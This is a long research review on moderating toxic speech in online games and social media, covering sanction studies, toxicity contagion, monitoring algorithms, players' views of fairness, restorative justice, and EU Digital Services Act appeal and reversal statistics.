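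Part of the fall in reports can be explained without any change in players' attitudes. Many of the sanctions included a restriction such as a public voice mute, which stops players from saying things in public voice chat that others would report. Moderators also replaced offensive names with generic ones like "User123" and could stop players from changing them again, so there was no longer an offensive name to report.

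The comparison group may also exaggerate the effect. Sanctions were sometimes late because moderators waited until a player had collected a certain number of reports. A player who was reported once and then behaved well would never have reached that number, and so would not appear in the study. Those who did appear had kept attracting reports, which would make the players they were compared with seem more improved. Matching the groups on data such as scores, deaths and shooting accuracy cannot correct for this, because those data do not cover how serious an offence was or how often the player had offended before.

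Stricter sanctions worked no better than milder ones. For voice chat, reports fell by 25% after stricter sanctions and 30% after milder ones, while days played fell by 21% and 7% respectively. This suggests that stricter sanctions drive people away without improving the conduct of those who stay, but moderators chose the severity and probably gave the stricter sanctions to worse offenders. The same comparison for text chat is weak evidence because only about 0.3% of those sanctions were milder.

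### Deletion at a threshold

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments by adults in the United States from the summer of 2022. A classifier scores each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hides the comment from the default view if the score is above one threshold, and deletes it and warns the commenter if the score is above a higher one.

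Comments just above and just below a threshold are almost the same, so any sudden difference in what their authors do next is probably an effect of the sanction. This method is called regression discontinuity. Here it is "fuzzy", because Facebook also deletes some comments below the threshold, for example after a user reports them, and spares some above it. The researchers therefore divide one jump by another:

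effect of deletion = (jump in later violations) / (jump in the chance of deletion).

Suppose the chance of deletion rises from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and authors just above it later commit an average of 0.06 fewer violations than authors just below it. Deletion then reduces later violations by 0.06/0.5, or 0.12 per author.

After a comment was deleted, people without a recent violation committed an estimated 0.12 fewer violations over the following week, compared with an average of 0.23 among authors just below the deletion threshold. They also wrote an estimated 4.6 fewer comments, compared with an average of 13. That works out to about 1.8 violations per 100 comments without deletion and 1.3 with it. Violations fell by about half, but the rate per comment fell by only about a quarter, and the rest of the drop came from people commenting less.

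After four weeks, people whose comment had been deleted were no longer writing significantly fewer comments, but they still had 0.19 fewer violations. In threads with up to 20 comments, deletion also led to 0.88 fewer violations by other people, although they wrote less too. Deletion had no clear effect in longer threads, and hiding a comment had no clear effect anywhere. Since Facebook had usually hidden the comments just below the deletion threshold, the study compares deletion with hiding, not with doing nothing.

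"Violations" here are comments that Facebook itself later hid or deleted. Nobody checked whether the original comments broke the rule either, and a classifier is most likely to misjudge comments close to the threshold. The researchers estimated how deletion affects people's later behaviour, and that effect could be much the same whether or not they deserved it.

### Talking instead of punishing

People learn from a sanction that they broke a rule, but it may not change their minds. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tested whether a conversation could be more persuasive. With the moderators of seven large Reddit communities, they contacted people who had recently had a comment removed that Perspective API also scored as toxic. Of those, 893 agreed to take part and were randomly assigned either to talk with a chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation.

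The researchers tried five approaches. In the first wave, the chatbot asked people why they had written the removed comment, then reasoned with them, told stories or explained the community's norms. Many people found this condescending. In the second wave, it began with a broader question about either what makes an online conversation productive or something the person had done online and was not proud of. The share of conversations with some self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%, and the share with hostility fell from 29% to 11%. One participant promised to try to "spread less toxicity online".

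The chatbots had no measurable effect on behaviour. Over the four weeks after the removal, people assigned to a chatbot did not differ significantly from the control group in the average toxicity of their comments, the share of toxic comments, further removals by moderators or how much they wrote. In the second wave, they were also no less likely to be suspended by Reddit. Even people who had reflective conversations improved no more than those who did not.

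This experiment was randomised, so the result does not depend on finding a suitable comparison group. But with 893 people spread over seven groups, it could have missed a modest benefit. People who had posted more toxic comments beforehand, and so most needed persuading, were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. The median conversation had only three messages from each side. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models, so a better chatbot might succeed. The study still shows why an operator should not count apologies or promises as evidence that its system works.

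### Does toxic speech spread?

The results for bystanders on Facebook suggest that one person's conduct affects other people's. Checking whether toxic players have toxic teammates is a hard way to test this, because friends who like to insult people may choose to play together, an infuriating opponent may provoke a whole team, and teammates may be reacting to each other.

*Uncovering the Viral Nature of Toxicity in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez, 2024) uses a method called instrumental variables to separate the effect of teammates' toxicity on a player from the player's effect on them. Suppose Sam plays one match with Kim, who is often toxic when playing with other people, and another with Lee, who rarely is. Sam had no part in those other matches, so Kim's record there cannot be a reaction to Sam. If Sam is toxic more often with teammates like Kim than with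 teammates like Lee, the teammates' behaviour is probably the cause.

In Warzone matches between teams of two, a teammate who was toxic 10 percentage points more often in other matches was 2.2 points more likely to be toxic in a given match. Players with such a teammate were about 0.16 points more likely to be toxic. Dividing the second increase by the first gives an estimate that a toxic teammate raises a player's own chance of toxic speech by 7.4 percentage points.

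Morrier and colleagues stress that the effects of a toxic teammate are 26 to 30 times the average player's rate of flagged speech. Because that rate is only about 0.25% per match, more than nine in ten players with a toxic teammate still say nothing that ToxMod flags. Among pairs matched by the game, which excludes friends who chose to play together, the increase was 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 5.2).

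The method assumes that Kim's record in other matches affects Sam only through Kim's toxic speech in this match. This could be wrong if people who often insult others are also reckless teammates, because Sam might then be swearing about how Kim plays. ToxMod also judges both players' speech, so if it mistakes their shared style of banter for toxicity, the study will count that banter as contagion.

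If the estimate is right, a missed violation is somewhat more harmful because it may lead to another. But if a wrongful sanction is nine times as bad as a miss, making a miss 7.4% worse only lowers the threshold from 0.9 to about 0.893. The spread of violations within a match is therefore a weak reason to punish people on less evidence.

*How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary* (Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez, 2025), a later study of Modern Warfare III, used the same kind of method. It found that exposure to toxicity affected how much people played soon afterwards and their own speech in the same match. Both effects depended on whether the speaker was an opponent or a teammate, whether a teammate belonged to the player's own group, and who won. An earlier version, *Uncovering the Effect of Toxicity on Player Engagement and its Propagation* (Morrier, Mahmassani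 and Alvarez, 2024), concluded that publishers have a commercial interest in dealing with toxic language. That interest may not match the players' idea of fairness, because a publisher could gain by muting a few people whose banter puts many others off, even if it breaks no rule.

### Choosing whom to listen to

Analysing every voice in every match is expensive. Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games*, tested a program that decides before each match which players to monitor. If catching a toxic player is worth 1 and monitoring costs *c*, it pays to monitor a player whose probability of toxic speech is above *c*. Just after a game's release, nobody knows these probabilities. The program therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty and monitors a player when

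estimated probability + *δ* × (uncertainty of the estimate) > *c*,

where *δ* sets how much the operator is willing to spend on learning. Methods that balance learning against immediate results in this way are called bandit algorithms, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

The researchers replayed a month of Modern Warfare III matches (207 million records, each covering one player in one match) as if the operator could listen to only some of them. The program used eight facts, including the player's skill, whether friends were on the team, and how many reports the player had received in the past day. The alternative in the table listened to players at random and kept monitoring anyone it had caught once.

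| Share of records monitored | Toxic cases found by the program | Found by following past offenders |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 22% |
| 30% | 72% | 48% |
| 50% | 85% | 66% |

Morrier and colleagues take this as evidence that toxic behaviour depends on the situation and is not just a trait of a few bad players, which would be an argument against lasting behaviour scores. But the alternative used a very crude measure of a player's history, and the program's eight facts included recent reports, which are part of that history. The comparison therefore shows that the program is efficient, but it is weaker evidence about why people are toxic.

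Efficient monitoring also changes who gets caught. Other things being equal, having friends on the team multiplied the odds of a flag by about 4.8, so the program would listen more often to groups of friends, whose banter is especially hard to judge. Each recent report against a player raised the odds by about 29%. A player like Nadia, whom four others keep reporting out of spite, would therefore be monitored more, and her remarks would be more likely to be misjudged. Players who reported others were also slightly more likely to be flagged, so the program would monitor them more too.

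### When the detector also measures success

Most of the Call of Duty figures come from the system that issues the sanctions. The number of flags such a system produces, *F*, depends on more than how people behave:

*F* = *N* × *v* × [*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*].

Here *N* is the number of times someone plays a match, *v* is the share of those that the system monitors, *r* is the share with a violation, *s* is the share of violations it catches and *f* is the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags. Better conduct lowers *F* by lowering *r*, but *F* also falls if people play less, if the operator monitors a smaller share of matches, or if a software update makes the detector more lenient.

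Suppose a detector monitors everything, makes no false flags and catches 90% of 10,000 violations a month, so it raises 9,000 flags. A year later it raises 5,130 a month, a fall of 43%. More than one explanation fits these figures.

| What players did | Violations in the game's voice chat | Share caught | Flags | Violations elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaved better | 5,700 | 90% | 5,130 | 0 |
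| Switched to coded insults | 10,000 | 51.3% | 5,130 | 0 |
| Moved some abuse to another app | 5,700 | 90% | 5,130 | 4,300 |
| Left, if they were frequent offenders | 5,700 | 90% | 5,130 | Unknown |

The operator's chart looks the same in all three cases, but the targets of the abuse would see a large improvement in the first and none in the second. In the third, the improvement depends on whether they are also abused on the other app.

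If ToxMod monitors both groups in the same way, a control group rules out a software update or a quiet month as the cause of a difference between them. It does not rule out the possibility that players learn to disguise their insults after a warning, because only the treatment group receives warnings. Research on good behaviour also leaves other explanations open. In a study of Warzone from December 2025 to February 2026, Modulate used ToxMod itself to identify friendly speech and found that sessions with such speech tended to last longer. Friendly speech may prolong sessions, but people may equally be friendlier on evenings when they are enjoying the game.

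The studies of sanctions and chatbots separate the explanations to different degrees.

| Study | What counts as misconduct | Departures | Coded language | Other channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call of Duty, 2024 figures on voice chat | The moderation system's own findings | Not separated | Not separated | Not covered |
| Li and colleagues | Reports by other players | Counted as days played | Visible if players report it | Not covered outside the game |
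| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Comments that Facebook hides or deletes | Counted as comments written | Visible only if Facebook acts on it | Not covered outside Facebook |
| Foote and colleagues | Perspective scores, moderators' removals and suspensions | Counted as comments written | Visible if moderators notice it | Covered across Reddit only |

Player reports are a useful check because a person can recognise an insult that a classifier misses, but players may stop reporting if they believe that software already monitors everything. Foote and colleagues' result is more convincing because they used several measures from different sources. A person who had only learned to avoid words that Perspective scores highly could still have had comments removed by moderators.

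A stronger test of voice moderation would use pools of players who meet only each other. The operator would randomly choose which pools have sanctions delayed, apply sanctions in the rest, and record a fixed random sample of matches in all of them. Reviewers who do not know which pool or month a recording comes from would judge the sample, including the parts that the software did not flag. The operator would also track who stopped playing and ask a random selection of players whether anyone had abused them, in the game or elsewhere. Because delaying sanctions harms people in those pools, the operator could exclude threats and other severe abuse from the delay.

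Even this test would not show whether the rule is a good one. Suppose the operator decides that "You are garbage" is always an offence and mutes the friend who said it. He stops saying it, the other friend plays in silence, and the blind reviewers, who apply the same rule, find fewer violations. Researchers would correctly conclude that the sanction worked. A ban on players naming their own identity could produce the same result, because people can learn to obey a bad rule as thoroughly as a good one.

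## Interviews and surveys: how sanctioned people judge the system

A player who stops saying "you are garbage" after a mute may still think the mute was unjust. Counts of later violations don't measure this, so researchers ask sanctioned people or read what they write about their penalties. Much of this work draws on procedural justice, a theory from social psychology that people judge an authority by how it reaches a decision as well as by what it decides. They care whether they can tell their side (voice), whether the authority applies the same rules to everyone (neutrality), whether it treats them with respect, and whether it gives reasons.

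Suppose two games each mute the friend for a day over the "garbage" remark. The first sends him the recording and the rule, and an employee responds when he explains how long the two have known each other. The second tells him only that he broke the code of conduct. The theory predicts that he will consider the first game fairer, although the penalty is the same. *Sympathy for the Devil* (Liu, Tang and Williams, 2025) summarises research in which people found a procedure fairer when they had a say, even if it did not affect the outcome. The usual explanation is that by listening to people, an authority shows that it values them as members of the group.

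### What punished players want to know

*Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation* (Kou and Gui, 2020) studied how League of Legends players make sense of automated penalties. Kou and Gui began with interviews but stopped after six because the players could not fully remember how they had explained their penalties, most of which were more than a month old. They instead analysed 112 discussions, with 3,970 comments, from Riot Games' own forum.

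Punished players wanted to know why others considered their words unacceptable, how the system had reached its decision, and what they could do next. Other players answered, and often sided with the system. One player thought "braindead monkey" was a fairly mild insult, and another replied that it was not. Players gave less helpful answers about how the system worked. One said a record improves by one level about every three months, and another called this "dangerously untrue". Riot had not published the details, so neither could prove the other wrong.

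Giving reasons seems to help. Ma, Li and Kou, in *Transparency, Fairness, and Coping*, surveyed 291 players about penalties in multiplayer games and found that explanations were associated with a stronger sense that moderation was transparent and fair. A survey of this kind cannot rule out that the games that explain their penalties are also fairer in other ways. *Explainable Moderation in Multiplayer Games* (2026) avoids this problem with an experiment in which players judged six explanations of an automated temporary ban. Notices that included evidence of the offence improved perceived fairness and players' emotional response. Techniques from explainable AI, which try to show how a model reached its output, added little to the best kind of notice that games already use.

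Quoting the offending message is much easier for operators than explaining a neural network. But the notices in Holland's (2025) experiment were fictional, according to the plan published beforehand, and people who have just lost their own account may be harder to satisfy. There is also some evidence from real sanctions. According to Kou and Gui's summary, Jhaver and colleagues found that explanations for removed posts on Reddit could help people learn a community's norms and lowered the odds of further removals.

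### Three complaints

Sanctioned people who call a decision unfair may mean different things. The League of Legends forum has examples of three complaints that need different remedies.

| Complaint | Example from the forum | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "I did not do it" | A player said that teammates had insulted and then reported them, although they had said nothing rude | Evidence in the notice, and a reviewer who can correct mistakes |
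| "I did it, but it is normal here" | A player complained that no other game they had played banned people for trash talk | A clearer rule, or a way for players to challenge it |
| "The sanction is too harsh" | A player said they had received a permanent suspension for trying a cheating program in practice mode | A published scale of penalties, and a reviewer who can reduce them |

Many appeal forms let people claim that the system made a mistake, but not object to the rule it applied. The friend from the voice channel never denied saying "garbage". He objected to the rule, so a reviewer who replays the recording and upholds the mute has not answered him.

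It is not always obvious which complaint someone is making. One forum user gave the example of a player who uses the words "kill yourself" to warn a teammate against attacking an opponent whose armour reflects damage. The message is tactical advice, so a system that punishes it has misclassified it, even though the player did type the words and might defend them as normal in the game. A reviewer who knows the game can correct the error without changing any rule.

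Complaints about harshness are common in discussions of permanent bans. In *Punishment and Its Discontents*, Kou (2021) analysed 197 discussions with 7,142 comments on Reddit's League of Legends forum and found five ways of understanding these bans. Some players saw them as deserved punishment, and others as a way to rid the community of people who would never change. Some thought Riot, the game's developer, was mainly protecting its income. Some argued that banned players return on new accounts, and others that nobody outside Riot could tell how it chose whom to ban.

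People disagreed about harshness partly because they disagreed about what a ban is for. One player approved of permanent bans because the offender loses everything they have bought or earned, which a temporary ban does not achieve. Another had lost to a highly skilled player who, after Riot banned their main account, was using a new one to play among weaker players. To the losing player, the ban had shifted the harm to strangers. Kou concludes that permanent bans do more to create a stereotype of "the most toxic player" than to teach anyone to behave. The discussions are evidence of players' views, but not of how banned players behave afterwards. Riot's current penalties can extend beyond a single account, which makes returning harder.

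One banned player admitted saying "bad things" but claimed to meet far worse players in every match. This is a complaint about neutrality, and a reviewer cannot answer it from that player's chat log alone. Kou suggests that platforms publish more about how often they ban people and how many banned players reform. To answer this player, Riot would also need to show how often it catches comparable offences.

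### Appeals that did not seem fairer

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on automated moderation of social media, which compared several forms of appeal with no appeal at all. None of them made people see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. This is unexpected if voice makes a procedure seem fairer, since an appeal gives people a chance to be heard.

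The appeals that participants wrote suggest a reason. People disputed the decision, but they also objected to the system's inconsistency, to automation, and to the aim of moderating content at all. A form for contesting one decision lets people raise these broader objections but gives the reviewer no power to act on them.

People may also doubt that anyone will respond to an appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users. Of these, 230 had appealed a decision, and some complained that they got no answer or could not reach a person. Another 245 had not appealed, in some cases because they did not know how or expected no response. An operator therefore cannot treat a lack of appeals as acceptance of its decisions. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* draws on interviews with people who had lost their Instagram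 or TikTok accounts. Transgender users and sex workers in particular described serious obstacles to recovering their accounts through the platforms' own appeals.

In design workshops reported in *Contestability for Content Moderation* (2021), people from communities that had experienced trouble with moderation proposed better communication, more compassion, and representation of people like themselves. Of these, only better communication could be achieved mainly by improving the appeal form.

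The experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues is good evidence against adding an appeal button just to make a system seem fair. But appeals can still help people by correcting mistakes. A player whom the system wrongly muted benefits from being unmuted, even if they remain angry about the mute.

### Being reported and feeling excluded

Liu and colleagues surveyed players of World of Tanks, an online battle game, in April 2019 and matched 1,217 players' answers to records of reports and battles from February to June. Players whom others reported more often felt more discriminated against and had a weaker sense of community. Those with a weaker sense of community later played less.

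Players who often reported others also felt more discriminated against, but reporting had no significant direct link to a weaker sense of community. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reporting tool gives these players a voice, while the people they report have none. This explanation is plausible, but the study could not compare players with and without the tool because every player had it.

The effect on play is much less certain than the effect on feelings. The researchers estimate that a 1% higher rate of being reported goes with 0.8% fewer battles overall, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.3% fewer to 1.7% more. Some of the reports also came after the survey that measured the feelings they were supposed to have caused, so players who already felt excluded may have behaved worse and attracted more reports. The sample was 97% male with an average age of 43. One of the three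 researchers had worked as a consultant for the game's operator but was not paid for this study.

The study also measured reports rather than sanctions. A player like Nadia, whom four others report out of spite, would count as a frequent offender in these data, and if she felt that the community had rejected her, she would be right.

### What complaints can and cannot show

Forum posts and interviews are good for finding out which explanations people want but don't get. If even a few players keep asking which of their messages broke the rule, the notices are leaving out something useful. But such studies cannot measure how often the system is wrong, because people who accept a penalty have little reason to write about it, and researchers usually see only the part of a chat log that someone chooses to post.

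Even a survey of every sanctioned person would be a poor measure of the error rate. Suppose 60% of people sanctioned correctly under the operator's written rule call their sanction unfair, as do 90% of people sanctioned wrongly. If 5% of sanctions are wrong, 61.5% of sanctioned people will call their sanction unfair. If 30% are wrong, the figure rises only to 69%. The error rate would be six times as high, but the survey result would differ by only 7.5 percentage points, which a change in the question's wording could also produce.

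A more basic objection is that sanctioned people have an interest in calling the system unfair. They may hope to get their accounts back, or prefer blaming a machine to admitting that they hurt someone. Research on people with less at stake partly supports this objection. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues had US Facebook users judge decisions that they believed came from contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. Users saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. Agreement probably matters at least as much to the person being punished.

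The objection is a good reason to distrust unchecked claims of innocence. It is much weaker against complaints about secrecy and missing evidence, because people who aren't trying to overturn a ban share these concerns. Players who report abuse want more sanctions, but they also complain that they cannot see how the system decides. The participants who preferred notices with evidence were judging invented bans, so they had no account to recover.

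### The people on the receiving end

Studies of sanctioned people include those the system punished by mistake but leave out those it failed to protect. An operator that listened only to sanctioned people would probably set its thresholds for sanctions too high, because it would never hear about the violations the system missed.

For *Addressing Interpersonal Harm in Online Gaming Communities* (2023), Xiao, Jhaver and Salehi interviewed 23 people who played the team shooter Overwatch or moderated its communities on Discord, a chat platform. One woman said hello in voice chat, and two strangers on her team responded with sexual remarks and a threat. She left the match in tears and no longer plays without a friend she trusts. Another woman said someone makes crude sexual comments to her in at least half of her matches. The researchers sought out people who had experienced harm, so these accounts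 show how a missed violation can affect a player, but not how common such abuse is.

Targets also complain about procedure. One said the game tells her only that "something" happened because of her report. Yin, Shen and Xiao (2026), in *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback*, found that players' belief in reporting depends on the developer's reputation, how transparent the process is, and whether it matches the community's values. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) applies the same standards to people who flag posts, including whether they can properly explain their objection.

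The claims of offenders and targets can conflict. If a notice quotes the exact remark, the offender may work out which of four teammates reported it and retaliate. If the operator waits to hear the offender's side, the target may face the abuse for longer. An operator can reduce both problems by immediately preventing the two players from contacting or meeting each other while it reviews the case, and by leaving details that identify the reporter out of the notice.

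### Repairing harm instead of punishing it

Restorative justice is an alternative to sanctions that starts from the needs of the person harmed. One common form is the victim-offender conference, in which a trained facilitator helps victim and offender discuss what happened, whom it affected and what would repair the harm. Taking part is voluntary, and the conference may end with an apology or a plan to change. Xiao and colleagues also consulted two facilitators and asked players to imagine such a conference about harm they had experienced or caused.

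Many targets would have attended a meeting with the offender if they believed the person sincerely wanted to make amends. They wanted to understand why the person had done it, explain how it felt, or hear an apology. None named punishment as something they wanted from the meeting. But some had already tried talking to the offender without success, and one participant feared that insincere apologies would become a "get out of jail free card". A transgender woman thought that one meeting could not change a transphobic player's mind.

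The offenders were less interested in a conference. Six interviewees said they had harmed others, and all six had also been targets. Only one clearly wanted to repair the relationship. Some preferred a ban, and others wanted to use the meeting to prove that the other person was to blame. One man had attacked a woman with sexist insults when he was 16, and she posted a recording. He was temporarily banned, which mattered little to him because he had a second account, but strangers sent him death threats and he abandoned his online identity. He later apologised to her, and he says a friend's advice to spend more time with people offline made him realise that insults hurt. But he said he would have found a conference boring at 16.

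Six people from one gaming community cannot show how most offenders would respond. Research on in-person restorative justice finds less reoffending and more satisfied victims, but offenders who volunteer may be readier to change than those who refuse. Restorative conferences also take time. A moderator told Xiao and colleagues that her team could already spend five or six hours in meetings before banning someone. At five hours each, 1,000 conferences would occupy nearly three people for a full working year. Conferences are therefore more realistic for a Discord server whose members meet every week than for strangers matched by a game for 20 minutes.

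Targets of abuse do not generally want to give up sanctions either. According to Kou, a survey by Schoenebeck and colleagues found that targets valued suspensions and the removal of abusive content as well as apologies, and rejected a single remedy for everyone. The friend who said "you are garbage" may not know that the stranger felt unwelcome, and a short message from her, passed on without her name, might do more than muting him. If he had threatened to come to her house, she should not have to talk to him before the operator removes him.

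## Appeal outcomes and reversed sanctions

A player who loses voice chat for saying "You are garbage, go back to the tutorial" can appeal the mute. The appeal may not improve his opinion of the system, but it can correct a mistake. The European Union now requires platforms to publish how often appeals reverse their decisions.

### Three levels of appeal

A sanctioned person can complain to the platform, take the dispute to an independent body or go to court. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, regulates the first two routes and still allows the third.

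| Level | Who decides | Effect of a decision for the user | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's own review | The platform | The platform reverses its decision | None |
| Independent dispute body | A certified body that the user chooses | Not binding on the platform | None, or a nominal fee |
| Court | A judge | Binding | Depends on the country |

Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, users can go to court at any stage, without trying the other two routes first. The right to complain covers sanctions for what people post or say. A ban for cheating may fall outside it, leaving the player with only the courts and whatever review the publisher offers.

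On August 31, 2026, the European Commission (2026) designated Reddit and Roblox, a platform where people build and play each other's games, as "very large online platforms", which puts them under the Act's strictest supervision. Reddit has 57.2 million monthly users in the EU and Roblox has 46.6 million. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) gives the threshold as 45 million. The designation adds duties such as assessing risks from illegal content, but it did not create the appeal rights. Both services already had to follow the general rules for online platforms, according to CyberInsider.

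The Commission counts Reddit and Roblox as online platforms because they distribute users' content to the public. A shooter game in which strangers only talk to each other during a match may not meet that test, so it is unclear whether the friend could use the Act to contest his mute.

### What the platform's own review must include

A platform must accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after it tells the person about its decision. People can complain about removals, reduced visibility, and full or partial suspensions. Those who reported something can also complain if the platform left it up. Very small companies are exempt.

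The Act requires a platform to reverse a sanction if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds to conclude that the content broke neither the law nor the platform's own terms, or if the complaint indicates that the person's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken". Someone can therefore admit to posting the content and still argue that the penalty is too harsh. The Act does not list a bad platform rule as a ground for reversal.

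Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording allows staff to oversee the process without reading each complaint, although it seems to promise that a person will. Users contested 165 million decisions in the Act's first two years. Having a person review each one for five minutes would have occupied about 4,000 people full time for those two years.

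A person reviewing a complaint also needs the user's reasons and evidence. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain their appeals or provide evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has since promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. On November 30, 2026, the Commission made these commitments legally binding and gave Meta four months to carry them out, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

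Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, doubts that a text box and attachments will be enough, because Meta apparently handles complaints with automated tools too. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, told her that the group had documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, and that account holders say their attempts to get redress under the Act have largely failed. People whose appeals succeeded have less reason to contact such a group, so these reports don't measure how often appeals fail. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and what part automation will play. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing the case does not mean it has found that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content.

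### What a reversal rate measures

Platforms reversed 30% of those 165 million contested decisions, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This reversal rate, the share of contested decisions that a reviewer overturns, may differ from the share of all decisions that were wrong, because people choose which decisions to contest.

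Suppose an operator issues 100,000 sanctions, and 5,000 of them are not supported by its own written rule. People who were wrongly sanctioned appeal 40% of the time, people whose sanctions were justified appeal 5% of the time, and the reviewers never make a mistake.

| | Sanctions | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Justified | 95,000 | 4,750 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 6,750 | 2,000 |

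Of the 6,750 appeals, 2,000 (30%) led to a reversal, although only 5% of all sanctions were wrong. The other 3,000 people who were wrongly sanctioned never appealed and remain sanctioned.

If the operator makes its appeal form so tedious that half of each group gives up, reviewers reverse 1,000 of 3,375 sanctions. The reversal rate is still 30%, but another 1,000 people keep a wrongful sanction. If the form instead deters only half of those with a justified sanction, the rate rises to 46%, even though reviewers correct no more sanctions than before the change. An operator could report either rate truthfully, but neither would show whether its sanctions had become more accurate.

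*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested a more demanding appeal form in a field experiment with the volunteer moderators of a Reddit community of over 29 million members. These moderators spent a lot of effort investigating appeals against bans. For four months, the researchers randomly assigned banned users either to the usual process or to one that asked for more information before a moderator saw the appeal. Many users did not provide it, so moderators saw only 30% of the appeals in the second group, and less than 10% of those with toxic wording. They still granted roughly as many appeals as in the first group.

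The extra step therefore saved the moderators work without reducing the number of people they let back in. If they would have granted 100 of 1,000 appeals without it and granted about 100 of 300 with it, the reversal rate rose from 10% to 33%.

The experiment does not show that everyone who gave up deserved their ban. Some people may have had a good case but little patience or poor English, and others may have won only because they wrote more. The experiment also measured the quality of an appeal by whether the moderators granted it, so it could not detect bans that the moderators were wrong to uphold.

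The Commission's 30% figure covers decisions under many kinds of rules, and the rate for toxic speech could be very different. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, not to remove content reported as illegal. In most appeals, therefore, a company is probably reviewing whether it applied its own rules correctly.

### What independent reviewers found

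Eleven certified bodies now hear disputes between users and platforms. According to the European Commission, such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. That is well above 30%, but the two figures describe different cases. People who go to an outside body may feel especially sure that they are right, and many have already lost an appeal to the platform.

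The most detailed figures come from Appeals Centre Europe, a body in Dublin. Its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, explains that reviewers ask whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, including any exceptions based on human rights. Its later announcement, *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), covers October 2025 to September 2026, and EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) gives the later numbers of eligible and reviewed cases.

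| | April 2025 to March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | More than 24,000 | 43,000 |
| Eligible disputes | 12,400 | More than 19,600 |
| Decisions after reviewing the content | 2,907 | Nearly 5,000 |
| Share of those overturned | 59% | 74% |

The two periods share six months, so the newest cases must differ from the older ones by more than the table shows. If reviewed cases were spread evenly across the first period and reviewers overturned a steady 59% of them, they must have overturned about 80% between April and September 2026.

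This rise does not show that platforms became less accurate, because the mix of cases also changed. Disputes about scams increased, including more than 1,000 cases in which people had reported a possible scam and the platform had left it up. Reviewers found a violation in 86% of these cases. Scams explain only a small part of the rise, however, since the later rate would still be around 71% without about 1,000 such cases. The Centre also began letting users give the platform a chance to reverse its decision at first contact, which may have changed which cases remained for review.

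### Wrongful removals and failures to remove

The overall rate combines two kinds of mistake, removing something the platform's rules allow and leaving up something they forbid. These figures from the earlier period separate the two.

| Dispute | Eligible disputes | Reviewed with the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left reported content up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
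| The platform suspended an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

About three-quarters of the reviewed cases concerned content that a platform had left up. The 59% is therefore mostly evidence of missed violations and does not measure the share of posts that platforms wrongly delete.

Disputes about abusive speech show the same contrast. Reviewers overturned 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave up reported hate speech (70%), but only 35 of 77 decisions to remove posts as hate speech (45%) and 17 of 40 decisions to remove posts as harassment or bullying (43%). This gap may partly reflect who files the complaints, so it does not by itself show that platforms are too lenient about hate. Organisations that monitor racism and antisemitism submitted many of the complaints about content left up, according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals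 system*. These groups can pick clear examples from everything they see, whereas a person whose post was removed can contest only that post.

A reversal can also reflect a different reading of the rule. When two language models applied the same Bluesky policy, one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it. Human reviewers can differ in the same way. The Centre's reviewers may have judged some of the 1,433 posts more strictly than the platform intended, and a second panel might have overturned a different set. To check for this, two reviewers could judge the same cases independently and publish how often they agree.

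### Cases without evidence

In the earlier period the Centre made more than 10,200 decisions, but it had seen the content in only 28% of them. In the other 7,378 cases the platform had not supplied the content, so the Centre made a "default decision" in the user's favour. Counting these as ordinary reversals would raise the reversal rate from 59% to 88%.

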